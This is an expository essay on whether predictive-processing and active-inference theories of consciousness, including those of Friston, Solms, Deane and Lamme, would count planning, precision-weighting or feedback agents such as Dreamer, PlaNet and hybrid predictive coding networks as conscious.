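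The rat on its habitual route and Dreamer can therefore get different verdicts on consciousness, even though neither is comparing futures. The difference is that the rat could start comparing them and Dreamer couldn't.

*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar switch for robots. The agent normally follows a trained policy, a mapping from states to actions. In a situation it wasn't prepared for, it simulates trajectories and uses them to revise that policy. Without evidence from these simulations, choosing an action reduces to what the paper calls feed-forward control "without deliberative thinking". *Active inference and artificial reasoning* likewise suggests that planning is the counterpart of "thinking" in active inference. These are claims about thinking, and a system might be conscious without thinking in this sense.

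### A program that plans but seems too simple

The T-maze agent raises an objection to the view that consciousness consists in weighing possible futures. Its model has only eight states, from four places and two possible positions for the food, and someone with a pocket calculator could work out its decisions in an afternoon. Yet the agent infers the consequences of its actions, represents several futures and selects among them, so it would be conscious if consciousness required nothing more.

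One reply is that depth comes in degrees. Friston expects it to rise and fall as people wake and sleep, and he notes that unconscious people respond only by reflex. He also mentions that studies of minimally conscious patients often ask them to imagine activities such as playing tennis, which draws on the ability to simulate. (Pennartz and colleagues caution that the brain activity in such tests might occur without awareness.)

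Whyte and colleagues used a simulation to explore the link between depth and sleep. Their model processed tones at two levels, with the lower level tracking each tone and the upper level tracking the longer pattern. They made the upper level less certain about how the pattern carries over from one moment to the next. The model's response to a break in the longer pattern almost disappeared, while its response to a single odd tone survived. Recordings from sleeping people show the same combination. But the researchers designed the change to reproduce that finding, and they say the model does not by itself explain why sleepers lose consciousness.

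On the graded view, the T-maze program might have a minute amount of consciousness, or too little to count. But depth is hard to measure. PlaNet simulates thousands of futures for every decision, while a person deciding where to have lunch may consider three or four, so PlaNet would rank higher if depth were the number of futures considered. Friston also connects depth to how long a system takes to return to the same state. For example, he goes to midnight mass every Christmas, while no virus lasts long enough to have such a routine. He adds that deep models usually have several levels, with the higher ones following slower events. People rank far above PlaNet on these last two measures, but Friston doesn't say how to combine the measures or how much depth is enough.

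Another reply is that the program has no model of itself. Friston emphasizes *my* future, and argues that self-consciousness requires a model that can distinguish oneself from others. The rat's program tracks its location but can't represent the difference between its own actions and another animal's, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

But adding that distinction would not be hard. A chess program already distinguishes its own moves from its opponent's and models the opponent as pursuing its own goals. If that is enough of a self-model, the same objection applies to a slightly larger program. If it isn't, consciousness requires a richer self-model, and the theory depends mainly on whatever makes it richer rather than on planning. The requirement may also exclude too much. Friston holds that consciousness requires self-consciousness, so a creature that couldn't tell itself from others would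 have no experience, not even of pain.

Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, offer a more radical reply. They treat the computations associated with consciousness as necessary but not sufficient, because the right kind of system has to carry them out. They imagine a digital assistant that gives such good answers that it passes a version of the Turing test. It would continue to exist just as well if it talked nonsense. A person's survival, by contrast, depends on how well she represents the world and acts in it. (They also distinguish systems that are conscious from systems that only simulate conscious ones.)

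Wiese and Friston's condition rules out the T-maze program, since where the rat goes doesn't affect the computer running it. The condition also rules out Dreamer and PlaNet, because their computers don't depend on good choices either. It would therefore not distinguish between these two agents, however they choose their actions.

Planning has a smaller role in their approach. If looking ahead is necessary for consciousness, an agent that can't do it isn't conscious, though being able to do it wouldn't prove that an agent is. They consider ruling out doubtful cases one of the main uses of necessary conditions, because failing a single condition is enough. It is therefore also important to know whether there can be experience without planning.

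### Experience without planning

Someone absorbed in a piece of music may have an intense experience without considering what to do next. Pennartz and colleagues note that experience continues in dreams and during passive watching, when a person has no intention of moving. These cases are a problem for the idea that consciousness *is* the weighing of futures, but not for Pennartz and colleagues' own view that consciousness helps with planning.

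Whyte and colleagues can say that the listener's beliefs are still available for making a choice. If the music became painfully loud, she could use what she heard to decide whether to leave. This defense is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up Friston's stronger claim. Consciousness would then consist in being ready to weigh futures, so a person could be fully conscious for an hour without weighing any.

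Listening involves looking ahead in a weaker sense, which might also help the claim that consciousness consists in weighing possible futures. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) discusses the philosopher Edmund Husserl's account of how people experience time. To hear a melody rather than separate notes, a listener must retain the notes just heard and anticipate the next. Husserl thought that all experience involves this retention and anticipation. But he distinguished implicit anticipation from explicitly looking forward to a planned event, and the listener doesn't compare any actions.

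If implicit anticipation is the kind of depth that matters for consciousness, Dreamer may have a little of it while it acts, because its latent state links the recent past to what comes next. The same is true of PlaNet, so the difference in how the two agents choose actions would no longer be relevant.

The most interesting reply is that attention is a kind of action. Whyte and colleagues include covert mental actions, such as attending to one thing instead of another, among the policies a person selects. A listener sitting still may therefore be selecting policies all the time.

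They illustrate this with binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one picture for a while, then the other, instead of a blend. In the model, the agent can attend to only one eye's picture at a time. The attended picture gives evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, and the other gives none. As the agent attends to one picture, it becomes less sure about the other, and so has more to learn by switching. A look is expected to give about 0.03 nats of information if the agent is already 90 percent sure what that eye is seeing, and about 0.08 if it has no idea. Eventually the agent switches, which in the model counts as a change in what the agent sees.

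This account predicts that if two pictures have the same effect on the eye, the one a person is about to look at will enter awareness sooner. Researchers can test that prediction. The broader claim that *every* experience involves selecting what to attend to would be harder to test, because a theorist could always suppose that some covert selection took place.

Counting attention as action also changes which artificial agents would be better candidates for consciousness. A planner such as PlaNet compares possible movements, but it cannot choose which parts of an image to process more precisely. Another agent might plan what to attend to, then choose its movements reactively, with a single pass through a policy network. By this standard, the second agent would be the better candidate.

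## Does consciousness fade when behavior becomes automatic?

A new driver has to think about every gear change, while an experienced driver rarely notices them. A theory proposed by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms (2019) in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* would explain the difference. He argues that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, which guides an animal when it doesn't yet have a reliable way to meet its needs, and that the animal no longer needs the feeling once it has learned one. Of the predictive theories of consciousness, this one most closely matches the contrast between working out an answer afresh and using a trained response.

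### Feeling and competing needs

Theories of consciousness often start with vision. Solms objects that people can perceive, learn and remember without being aware of it, so explaining how vision works will always leave open why seeing comes with experience. He thinks hunger and pain are different, because it makes no sense to speak of a feeling that nobody feels.

Solms argues that feeling developed from homeostasis, the process that keeps body temperature, oxygen and other essentials within safe limits. In his view, feeling arises when an organism has several needs and must decide which to put first in a situation it can't predict. An animal can't eat and sleep at the same time, for example, and food can't make up for a lack of sleep. Homeostasis alone is not enough, since people don't feel their bodies regulating their blood pressure, and Solms doesn't believe that thermostats are conscious.

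Breathing shows how a need can become conscious. People usually breathe without noticing. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an animal trapped in a burning building, where ordinary breathing no longer works. The need for air now takes priority, and the animal feels that it is suffocating. The animal can keep moving in one direction if the feeling eases, or try something else before it is too late if the feeling gets worse.

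### Adjusting precision

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, express this idea in the mathematics of predictive coding. For a single signal, the prediction error $e$ and the free energy $F$ are

$$e = \varphi(M) - \psi(Q) \qquad\qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\omega e^2 - \log \omega\big)$$

Here $M$ is an action and $\varphi(M)$ is the sensation that follows it. $Q$ is the system's estimate of the state of its body or surroundings, and $\psi(Q)$ is the sensation that this estimate predicts. The precision $\omega$ is the system's confidence in the signal. In the formula for $F$, the first term gives errors more weight when precision is high. The second term lowers $F$ as precision rises. Without it, the system could minimize $F$ by setting precision to zero and ignoring every error.

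The system can reduce $F$ by changing any of three quantities:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial M} \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial Q} \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial \omega} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\omega} - e^2\Big)$$

An animal that feels colder than it expected can move into the sun (action), revise its estimate of how cold it is (perception), or change how much weight it gives the signal (adjusting precision). Solms and Friston identify consciousness with the third.

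According to the last equation, precision settles at $1/e^2$. If the errors have been about 0.5, then precision is 4 and $F$ is −0.19. If the errors grow to 2 and precision stays at 4, $F$ rises to 7.31. Lowering precision to 0.25 brings $F$ back down to 1.19. Solms and Friston write, "Inferred precision is felt uncertainty." In the theory, such a fall in confidence feels bad and a rise feels good.

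Solms and Friston give every signal and every plan its own precision, so an urgent need can receive more precision even when the plans for meeting it have little. A starving animal, for example, can be very confident that it is hungry but have little confidence in its plans for finding food.

### Automation as the aim of learning

Solms regards feeling as a temporary aid. Animals inherit some responses, such as freezing or fleeing when afraid, but these can't cover every situation. Feeling guides animals' choices while they learn new responses, and the goal of this learning is to make the new responses as automatic as the inherited ones. Solms says the same of conscious thinking, which "becomes unconscious just as soon as it possibly can."

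Remembering can reverse the process. When a surprise makes a person recall a memory, the memory becomes open to change again, and Solms thinks she is conscious of it while she revises it. He quotes Freud's remark that "consciousness arises instead of a memory-trace" and takes it to mean that people experience only the part of their knowledge that has not yet settled.

Solms and Friston find it easy to imagine an organism or machine whose precision values are set so that it responds to errors automatically. They add that much of the human nervous system works this way.

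Amortized control resembles this kind of automation. Maisto and colleagues' simulated rat also fits the pattern, because it went back to planning when a missing reward made it uncertain.

In Solms's theory, a person's experience of a task fades as the task becomes automatic, and she feels another need instead. This doesn't imply that she becomes less conscious overall. A commuter driving home by habit may notice that she is hungry or worry about a meeting. An artificial agent with only one task has no other need that could take the task's place.

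### Planning and feeling can come apart

Friston identified consciousness with inference about one's own future. Planning has a smaller role in Solms's theory. An animal feels an unmet need, and thinking, which Solms follows Freud in describing as virtual action, is one way of dealing with it. The feeling involves some anticipation, since the animal registers whether its prospects are getting better or worse, but it can do that without comparing a list of alternatives.

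A planner can therefore fail Solms's condition, and a fast reaction can be part of a process that meets it. Solms says people feel instinctive emotions because instinct can't predict everything that will happen. An animal may flee before considering any options and still feel afraid, because it doesn't know whether fleeing will work.

| Case | Compares futures when choosing | Adjusts its confidence as events unfold | Has competing needs |
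|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | yes | no, it starts each search with the same spread | no |
| T-maze agent with fixed precision | yes | no | no |
| T-maze agent that infers its precision | yes | yes | no |
| Dreamer acting | no | only through the spread its encoder outputs | no |
| Frightened animal fleeing | not necessarily | yes | yes |

Neither PlaNet nor Dreamer meets the condition, so it gives no reason to treat them differently.

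The equations adjust precision step by step, but this adjustment could also be amortized. A trained network could output a suitable precision in a single pass, as Dreamer's encoder does for its estimate of the current state. Solms and Friston might call such an agent automatic and deny that it feels anything, but they would then need to explain why the same change in confidence is felt when a system reaches it step by step and not when a network produces it in a single pass.

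Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, varied precision while keeping the planner the same. Their agents lived on a 36-square grid and died if they ran out of food or water. They also had to manage their air, which ran low on water squares, though running out of it couldn't kill them. Every agent compared all 125 possible sequences of three moves before acting.

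One agent sensed each of its needs correctly 65 percent of the time. Another, with the same total precision, sensed its most urgent need correctly 90 percent of the time and its other needs 57 percent of the time. The second agent survived to the end of 41 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for the first. An agent that instead sensed its least urgent need more precisely did worse than both. About half the second agent's advantage disappeared when its planner could not use the adjusted precision.

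Two agents can plan equally far ahead and still handle precision very differently. Grimbly and colleagues don't claim that any of their agents are conscious. Their agent also doesn't do quite what Solms describes, because the researchers wrote a rule that assigns precision based on how urgent a need is, not on how well the agent's actions are turning out.

### Confidence in one's own actions

The philosopher George Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, also denies that planning is enough for consciousness. Deane argues that to be conscious, an agent that chooses actions by their expected free energy must also estimate how reliably its own actions will bring about the outcomes it prefers. Deane calls this estimate "subjective valuation" because the agent may be more or less confident than it should be.

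People make such estimates over many timescales. Someone watering a plant expects water to come out when she tips the can and the plant to grow over the following weeks. A musician who progresses more slowly on a difficult piece than she expected feels bad, which pushes her to try something easier. Deane explains depersonalization, a condition in which the world can seem flat and unreal, as a loss of confidence in one's control across all situations.

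The T-maze agent from 2016 makes a very simple estimate of this kind when it infers its confidence in its own scores. That is not enough for Deane's theory, which requires estimates at several levels, from small movements to distant goals. Deane thinks nematode worms are unlikely to be conscious, partly because a hungry nematode searches at random, whereas rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane's theory is therefore closer than Solms's to theories that require a model of the future.

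The two theories also differ on habit. Deane thinks that even controlling small movements involves some feeling, because a person tracks whether each movement is going as well as she expected. A practiced pianist does not have to decide where to put her fingers, but she notices when a key sticks. On this view, practice might reduce the feeling that accompanies an action without removing it.

### An agent designed to have feelings

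Solms and colleagues are developing an artificial agent based on his theory. It has three competing needs, which it must meet to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world. The agent prioritizes one need and adjusts its confidence in its plans for meeting that need as it carries them out. It handles the others with stereotyped actions whose confidence is fixed. If the theory is right, the agent would pursue the prioritized need consciously and handle the others automatically, and this division would shift whenever its priorities changed.

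Solms and colleagues discuss a test used on animals. Zebrafish, for example, come to prefer a place where they have received a pleasurable drug, even though the drug does nothing for their survival. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study consciousness in animals and machines chose this as the most compelling single test. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass. It would return to a place that no longer meets its need, as long as the signals that used to accompany what it needed still appear there. They had not reported such an experiment when they published the prediction.

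They accept that passing would prove little, because a program without feelings could behave the same way if a faulty sensor registered the drug as food. They put more weight on the mechanism. Their agent never has direct access to its simulated body, so its estimate of what it needs can be wrong, and they argue that this gives it its own point of view.

But a phone can also misjudge how much charge is left in its battery. Being able to be wrong about one's own state is too common to show that a system feels anything. The argument has to rest on how the agent ranks its needs and adjusts its confidence, and so on the claim that doing this is what feeling consists in. (Conscium, a company that Solms advises according to an interview published by PRISM, helped fund both this work and the foraging study.)

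### Why would adjusting precision feel like anything?

Solms thinks it is reasonable to ask why vision doesn't go on "in the dark", without any experience, but perverse to ask the same about feeling. The second question is perverse if "feeling" already means something conscious. But the equations describe only errors and precisions, and a few lines of code can carry out the rule for $\omega$. The theory still has to establish whether the process they describe is a feeling.

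Solms and colleagues also offer an argument about why experiences differ in quality. An animal can't combine its needs into one total, because reducing its hunger won't prevent it from suffocating. It must therefore treat hunger and suffocation as different in kind, and they suggest that the different qualities of experience may come from this. But a spreadsheet also keeps height and weight in separate columns, so keeping quantities apart may be necessary for experiences to differ in quality without being enough to produce any experience.

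A referee told Solms and Friston that their theory explains consciousness by its function, and so faces the same problem as other theories of that kind. They replied that experience is more closely tied to the function of feeling than to that of vision. But they conceded that unconscious errors, weighted by precision, could conceivably serve the same function. They compared this to walking, which doesn't strictly require legs, although people do walk on legs.

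This reply is reasonable as an account of how animals evolved, but much less helpful for judging machines. If unconscious processes could do what feeling does, finding that an artificial agent performs the function doesn't show whether it feels. Solms and Friston say elsewhere in the paper that their mechanism provides sufficient conditions for feeling, but the concession makes that claim harder to defend.

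### Is practiced action really unfelt?

A skilled driver who can't recall changing gear may not have experienced it, or she may have experienced it and immediately forgotten. Her report would be the same either way. Everyday examples like this are therefore only weak evidence that automatic actions are unconscious, and laboratory studies have to separate awareness from memory.

Solms and colleagues note that an image held perfectly still relative to the eye soon fades from view. They take this as a sign that people stop experiencing what they can fully predict. But the image might fade because cells in the visual system respond less and less to a constant input, whatever the brain predicts.

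Steady pain is a harder case, because someone who has had the same backache for months can predict exactly how it will feel, but it still hurts. If the error $e$ stays constant, the equation for precision brings $\omega$ to $1/e^2$, where it stops changing. If feeling is the *adjustment* of precision, the pain should then disappear. Solms sometimes describes feeling this way, but sometimes seems to identify it with precision itself. Under the second description, the steady pain could continue, but a machine with fixed precision might also have feelings, and the contrast with automatic behavior would be lost.

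Solms can reply that a living body never reaches such a steady state, because conditions inside and outside it are always changing. He can also say that the pain represents a need the person still doesn't know how to meet. That is plausible, but it means that being able to predict a sensation is not enough to make it unconscious, and that practice would remove a feeling only if it also met the need behind it.

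### Children born without most of the cortex

Solms supports his theory by arguing that the brainstem generates feeling. Small injuries to the upper brainstem can cause coma, while people can lose large parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and remain conscious. Part of his evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cortex before birth.

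Merker (2007) argues that these children are conscious. He spent a week with five of their families and saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and cry in ways that suited the situation. Some preferred particular toys or tunes, and some kicked trinkets hung within their reach to make noise. Parents could also tell when a child briefly became unresponsive during a seizure and when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 primary caregivers about behavior that might indicate consciousness.

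This evidence is a good reason not to assume that such children feel nothing, but it is indirect. Smiling and crying might occur without experience, and caregivers may see more in a child's behavior than a stranger would, rightly or wrongly. Some of the children may also have working cortex. The case report *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* notes that part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the cortex, sometimes survives.

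*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) rejects Merker's conclusion and describes a consensus in neuroscience that human experience requires the cortex. Brainstem injuries cause coma, but that doesn't prove that the brainstem produces experience. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* explains that defenders of the cortex compare the regions beneath it to a television's power supply, which the television needs to show a picture but which doesn't produce the picture.

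If Merker is right, the children's feelings would be evidence that experience doesn't require the elaborate planning a healthy cortex makes possible. If the critics are right, Solms loses his main reason for placing feeling in the brainstem. He could still hold that feeling consists in adjusting precision, since he already thinks brainstem signals change the precision of neurons in the cortex.

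## Does repeated inference matter more in perception than in action?

Solms bases his theory on feeling, but many predictive theories start with perception. They tie what a person experiences to what her brain infers about the causes of its sensory signals. On such a view, how she chooses an action may be irrelevant. Dreamer and PlaNet choose their actions differently, but both estimate their current state with one pass through a trained encoder. A theory based only on perception would therefore give no reason to treat them differently.

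### Experience as the best explanation

In 2008 the philosopher Jakob Hohwy and two colleagues suggested that people consciously perceive whatever hypothesis best accounts for their sensory signals. Hohwy and Seth (2020), in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, call this only a starting point, because it doesn't give a sufficient condition for consciousness.

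In Hohwy's version, the winning hypothesis must be precise as well as accurate, which in predictive theories means that the person is paying attention. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, illustrates this with two photographs of an airplane. In the second, the airplane is missing an engine and there are splashes of mud across the picture. The splashes draw the viewer's attention, so her brain keeps its earlier hypothesis about the picture underneath and she misses the change. Rorot adds that the proposal concerns conscious access and doesn't cover what produces experience.

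The proposal specifies what the brain concludes but not how it gets there. For the blurred shape that was either a bag or a dog, a trained network could assign 75 percent to the bag in one pass, and a predictive coding network could reach the same figure after fifty steps. In both cases, "bag" is the more probable interpretation. To argue that the steps themselves matter, a theorist needs another reason, and the usual one comes from how signals travel through the visual system.

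### A fast sweep, then feedback

When a picture appears, signals first travel forward from the eye through a series of visual areas. This sweep takes about 150 milliseconds and is enough for people to recognize many objects and get the gist of a scene, such as whether it shows a beach or a street. Later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and this feedback lasts longer. It adds context and helps the brain interpret objects that are blurred or partly hidden.

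Hohwy and Seth describe the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory as linking experience to feedback within the perceptual areas of the cortex, without requiring the frontal areas involved in reasoning and control. If Lamme is right, a forward sweep could identify a dog without the person experiencing a dog.

Hohwy and Seth point out that many other theories require top-down signals. Integrated information theory, for example, gives a system with only forward connections a consciousness score of zero. Hohwy and Seth cite a 2001 experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh, in which people's conscious perception of motion depended on intact top-down signals within the visual cortex. The anesthetic propofol also seems to disrupt such signals when it makes people unconscious. These findings are good evidence that human consciousness depends on top-down signals, but they don't show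 what those signals contribute. Anesthetics change much else in the brain, and top-down signals might be necessary for working out how something is moving, whether or not the person experiences it.

Predictive theories hold that feedback carries predictions. In some experiments that support this, people became aware of a hidden picture sooner when they correctly expected it. But a system can use expectations without repeating its inference. Dreamer's encoder takes in the agent's recurrent state along with each new image, so earlier inputs influence its estimate even though it needs only one pass per image.

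### A first guess that the network refines

The forward sweep is a problem for standard predictive coding, which needs many rounds of feedback to interpret a picture and so seems too slow to explain what people can recognize in 150 milliseconds. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, proposed that the brain uses both methods. In their model, the forward sweep is amortized inference and the feedback that follows is iterative inference. (Several of the same researchers had combined a policy network with a planner in a similar way.)

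The network has several levels, with the image at the bottom. Each level $i$ holds an estimate $\mu_i$, which the network sets and then adjusts:

$$\text{first guess: } \mu_i = f_{\phi_i}(\mu_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{refinement: } \mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \kappa\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu_i}$$

Trained connections $f_\phi$ make the first guess by calculating each level's estimate from the level below. To refine that guess, each level predicts the activity of the level below it. The free energy $F$ grows with the errors in these predictions, and each step reduces $F$ by making a small change to the estimates, scaled by the step size $\kappa$. Once the estimates settle, the network adjusts $f_\phi$ so that its next first guess will be closer to the refined answer, and it gradually learns to skip the refinement.

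A trained first guess saves time by starting refinement closer to the best estimate. Suppose a car looks 10 meters away to a person who expected it to be 6 meters away, and the two estimates are equally reliable. The best estimate is 8 meters. With a suitable step size, each refinement halves the remaining error, so a program that starts at 6 moves to 7, then 7.5, 7.75 and 7.88. If it stops when the next change would be less than 0.1 meters, it takes four steps. It takes one step from a trained guess of 7.7 and none from 7.9.

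### What happened with handwritten digits

Tschantz and colleagues tested the network on small images of handwritten digits. It had 784 units for the pixels, two levels of 500 units, and 10 units at the top, one for each digit. They compared it with a standard predictive coding network, which lacks the trained first guess, and allowed both a fixed number of refinement steps per image.

| Steps per image | Standard predictive coding | Hybrid network |
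|---|---|---|
| 10 | failed to learn the task | about as accurate as with 100 steps |
| 25 | became slowly less accurate during training | stayed accurate |
| 50 | roughly matched the hybrid, then began to decline | stayed accurate |
| 100 | no significant difference from the hybrid | no significant difference from the standard network |

In another test, the hybrid network stopped refining its guess once its average squared prediction errors, summed across levels, fell below 0.005. As training went on, the number of refinement steps dropped toward zero without reducing accuracy, and a fully trained network could classify the digits from its first guess alone.

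The researchers then trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 until it needed almost no refinement, and switched to the digits 5 to 9. The number of refinement steps rose sharply. The trained connections make poor guesses about new digits, which produce large errors, and the network keeps refining until the errors are small. No separate part of the program detects that an image is unfamiliar.

Refinement also helped when training data were scarce. With only 100 training images instead of the full 60,000, the first guess was much less accurate, but the hybrid network still performed well after refining it. The network's uncertainty about which digit the image showed fell during refinement.

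These results show that the two kinds of inference can work together in one network, and that the balance between them can shift with practice. They don't show that the brain works this way, though other findings fit the idea. For example, Tschantz and colleagues cite brain imaging by Mohsenzadeh and others in which harder visual tasks involved more feedback.

### What the digit network implies about experience

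People experience a scene's overall context when they get its gist, and fine detail when they look closely at something. Tschantz and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two kinds of prediction in their model could explain why these experiences feel different, an idea they find "intriguing to consider".

They don't say that the amortized mode is unconscious, and their description of gist perception, in which a person experiences the overall context, suggests the opposite. This need not contradict Lamme, because the 150-millisecond figure shows only when the brain has enough information to identify the gist. Experience of the gist could still depend on feedback that arrives slightly later.

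The digit network is a problem for the view that experience consists in refinement, because with enough training the network no longer needs any. If the brain worked the same way, the view would imply that people stop seeing whatever they have learned to recognize perfectly, such as a spouse's face.

One reply is that no scene is ever perfectly familiar. The light changes and faces move, so there is always some error left to reduce. Another is that feedback can occur without correction. Even when the network's first guess about a well-learned digit needs no correction, the network still has to send predictions down and compare them with the activity below to check it. That feedback could be enough for experience on Lamme's theory, but not on a theory that requires the brain to revise its estimate.

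### The predictive workspace

Some theories of consciousness require more than feedback or repetition. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a network of long-range connections between the frontal and parietal cortex, which makes it available to the rest of the brain. Earlier activity in the sensory areas is unconscious, even if it identifies the object correctly. The change is sudden and relatively late, and researchers call it ignition.

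Whyte and Smith developed a predictive version of this theory in 2021. As Rorot explains, they define conscious access as inference at a level that is deep enough in time to integrate the faster processing below it and put it in context. For example, someone listening to a sentence has to identify each sound quickly but keep track of the whole sentence for several seconds to say what it was about. Depth in this sense doesn't mean simulating alternative futures.

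Whyte and Smith's simulations reproduced brain recordings and behavior from experiments in which people fail to notice a picture, either because a second image hides it or because they are attending to something else. Both the strength of the signal and the amount of attention affected whether the simulated agent gained access to the picture. These results support the theory as an account of access, though not necessarily of experience.

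The predictive workspace also connects perception to action. Hohwy had suggested that ignition happens when a hypothesis has enough evidence for the brain to stop revising it and start choosing what to do. To compare actions, the brain has to hold its view of the situation fixed. Conscious access would then begin when the revising stops, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that people experience only what their brains are still working out.

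Stephen Fleming's rival model explains ignition without appealing to action. In this model, the brain separately infers whether it is aware of anything at all, and its beliefs must change greatly for it to conclude that it is. Rorot suggests distinguishing the two accounts with an experiment in which the presence and absence of a stimulus produce equal prediction errors and both call for an action. Ignition should still occur if the predictive workspace account is right, but not if Fleming's model is.

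### A world model that includes itself

In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) set out three conditions for consciousness. First, the system must simulate a world model, which determines what it can know or act on. Second, inferences must compete to enter that model, and only those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty succeed. The third condition, which they call epistemic depth, is that the system must repeatedly share its beliefs throughout all its levels, so that the world model contains the knowledge that it exists.

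For example, while a person watches a dog, her world model might contain a park with a dog in it. It includes "dog" because that interpretation outcompeted "fox" by fitting better with the leash and the owner. Sharing this conclusion with every level would change how she processes the sounds and shapes around her, and would also add to the model the information that it is perceiving something. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this from self-consciousness, because the knowledge is spread across the whole model. In their mathematical version, a further model controls how much weight each layer of inference gets.

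*The Awareness-First Theory* describes the result as a loop "in which the model includes itself". An engineer could fairly easily meet part of this condition by adding a network that estimates how reliable the other networks are and adjusts their influence. The program would then represent something about its own processing. Claiming that it knows it exists would go much further, and claiming that there is something it is like to be the program would go further still.

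Dreamer meets the world-model condition. Competition between interpretations is harder to find, because the 2019 version's encoder outputs a single bell curve for the latent state. Dreamer also has no model that monitors and adjusts its own inference. PlaNet falls short in the same ways, because it compares thousands of futures to choose an action, not to interpret its observations. The T-maze agent does better on competition, since it weighs alternative states against one another, but it doesn't model its own inference as a whole either.

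### Does memory over time count as feedback?

Engineers call Dreamer's world model recurrent because each latent state feeds into the next, while neuroscientists use the same word for feedback between visual areas. The table lists these two properties separately.

| System | Revises its estimate of one observation | Sends predictions from higher to lower levels | Carries a state forward in time |
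|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer and PlaNet when acting | no | no | yes |
| Hybrid network, new digit | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid network, well-learned digit | no | yes, to check its first guess | no |
| T-maze agent with repeated updates | yes | no, it has only one level | yes |

Dreamer's recurrence differs from the kind Lamme describes. While the agent acts, one network processes each image without input from the recurrent state, and the program combines that network's output with the recurrent state only afterward. Dreamer's decoder goes from the latent state back to an image, but the program uses its reconstruction errors only to train the weights. In predictive coding, such errors also correct the estimate of the present scene.

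The contrast is less sharp when the scene stays still. A robot standing in front of a half-hidden object receives almost the same image many times. Each image updates its latent state, so its estimate of the object may improve from frame to frame. The Sokoban network likewise solved more levels after waiting in front of an unchanging picture. Brains don't receive separate frames, since light keeps reaching the eye while feedback is under way. Memory over time can therefore provide some refinement, but it doesn't provide a path from the agent's interpretation of a scene back to its early processing of the image, which Lamme's theory requires.

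The predictive workspace requires levels that work at different speeds. Dreamer updates its whole recurrent state at every time step. Some numbers in that state may change slowly, which a researcher could check in a trained agent, but the design has no slower level that provides context for a faster one.

The standard active inference agent repeats its belief updates within each time step. Whyte and colleagues write the update for the belief $s_\tau$ about one moment as

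$$\varepsilon_\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln \mathbf{B}s_{\tau-1} + \ln \mathbf{B}^{\dagger}s_{\tau+1}\big) + \ln \mathbf{A}^{\mathsf T}o_\tau - \ln s_\tau \qquad\qquad s_\tau \leftarrow \sigma\big(\ln s_\tau + \varepsilon_\tau\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ carries the previous moment's belief forward, $\mathbf{B}^{\dagger}$ carries the next moment's belief backward, and $\mathbf{A}$ brings in the observation. The error $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the gap between the belief these three sources support and the agent's current belief. The program adds the error, uses the softmax $\sigma$ to turn the result back into probabilities, and repeats. Whyte and colleagues interpret $\ln s_\tau$ as the average voltage of a group of neurons and $s_\tau$ as their firing rate.

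This is repeated inference in perception, but the signals pass between moments instead of between levels. Larger agents of this kind have levels, and the states at one level serve as observations for the next. These agents come closer to what Lamme and the workspace theorists describe.

In the T-maze itself, the repetition is only a convenience. With eight possible states, a program could calculate the exact beliefs in a single step. If repetition mattered for its own sake, switching to the exact method would count against the agent being conscious, even though its beliefs would be at least as accurate. It seems more plausible that feedback matters because of what it achieves, such as combining information across a scene. (Whether a network without feedback could achieve the same thing is a further problem.)

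Vilas, Auksztulewicz and Melloni (2021), in *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness*, argue that proposals based on active inference need refinement before they amount to a theory of the process behind consciousness. They recommend implementing and testing the ideas in computational models. For Dreamer, such a model would have to specify which signals return to which level, and whether they must change the estimate on arrival.

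### Looking as part of seeing

Perception and action are not fully separate, because people choose where to look. If someone stares at a fixed point for long enough, objects at the edge of her view can fade from awareness, an effect called Troxler fading. In an active inference model that Whyte and colleagues review, the agent has to keep its gaze on the center, so it gets only vague information about the edges. The agent also assumes that things may change while it isn't looking.

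Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that a dot is at the edge, and assumes a 5 percent chance at each moment that a dot will vanish or a missing one will appear. With no useful evidence, its confidence falls to 67 percent after 10 moments and 56 percent after 20. Whyte and colleagues interpret this loss of confidence as the dot fading from awareness. One glance would restore the agent's confidence. The fading is caused by updates from one moment to the next, which is the kind of recurrence Dreamer has.

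Binocular rivalry also seems to involve action. People switch more slowly between seeing one eye's image and the other's when they attend to something else, and rewards change how long they see each image. Whyte and colleagues argue that these findings are hard to explain if the switches come only from noise or tired neurons, but make sense if the brain is choosing where to attend.

Even so, a trained network could make that choice in one pass. Hohwy and Seth add that action might be necessary for consciousness at every moment, or only as part of a creature's history. If only the history matters, a system that learned to perceive by acting could be conscious regardless of how it chooses its actions now.

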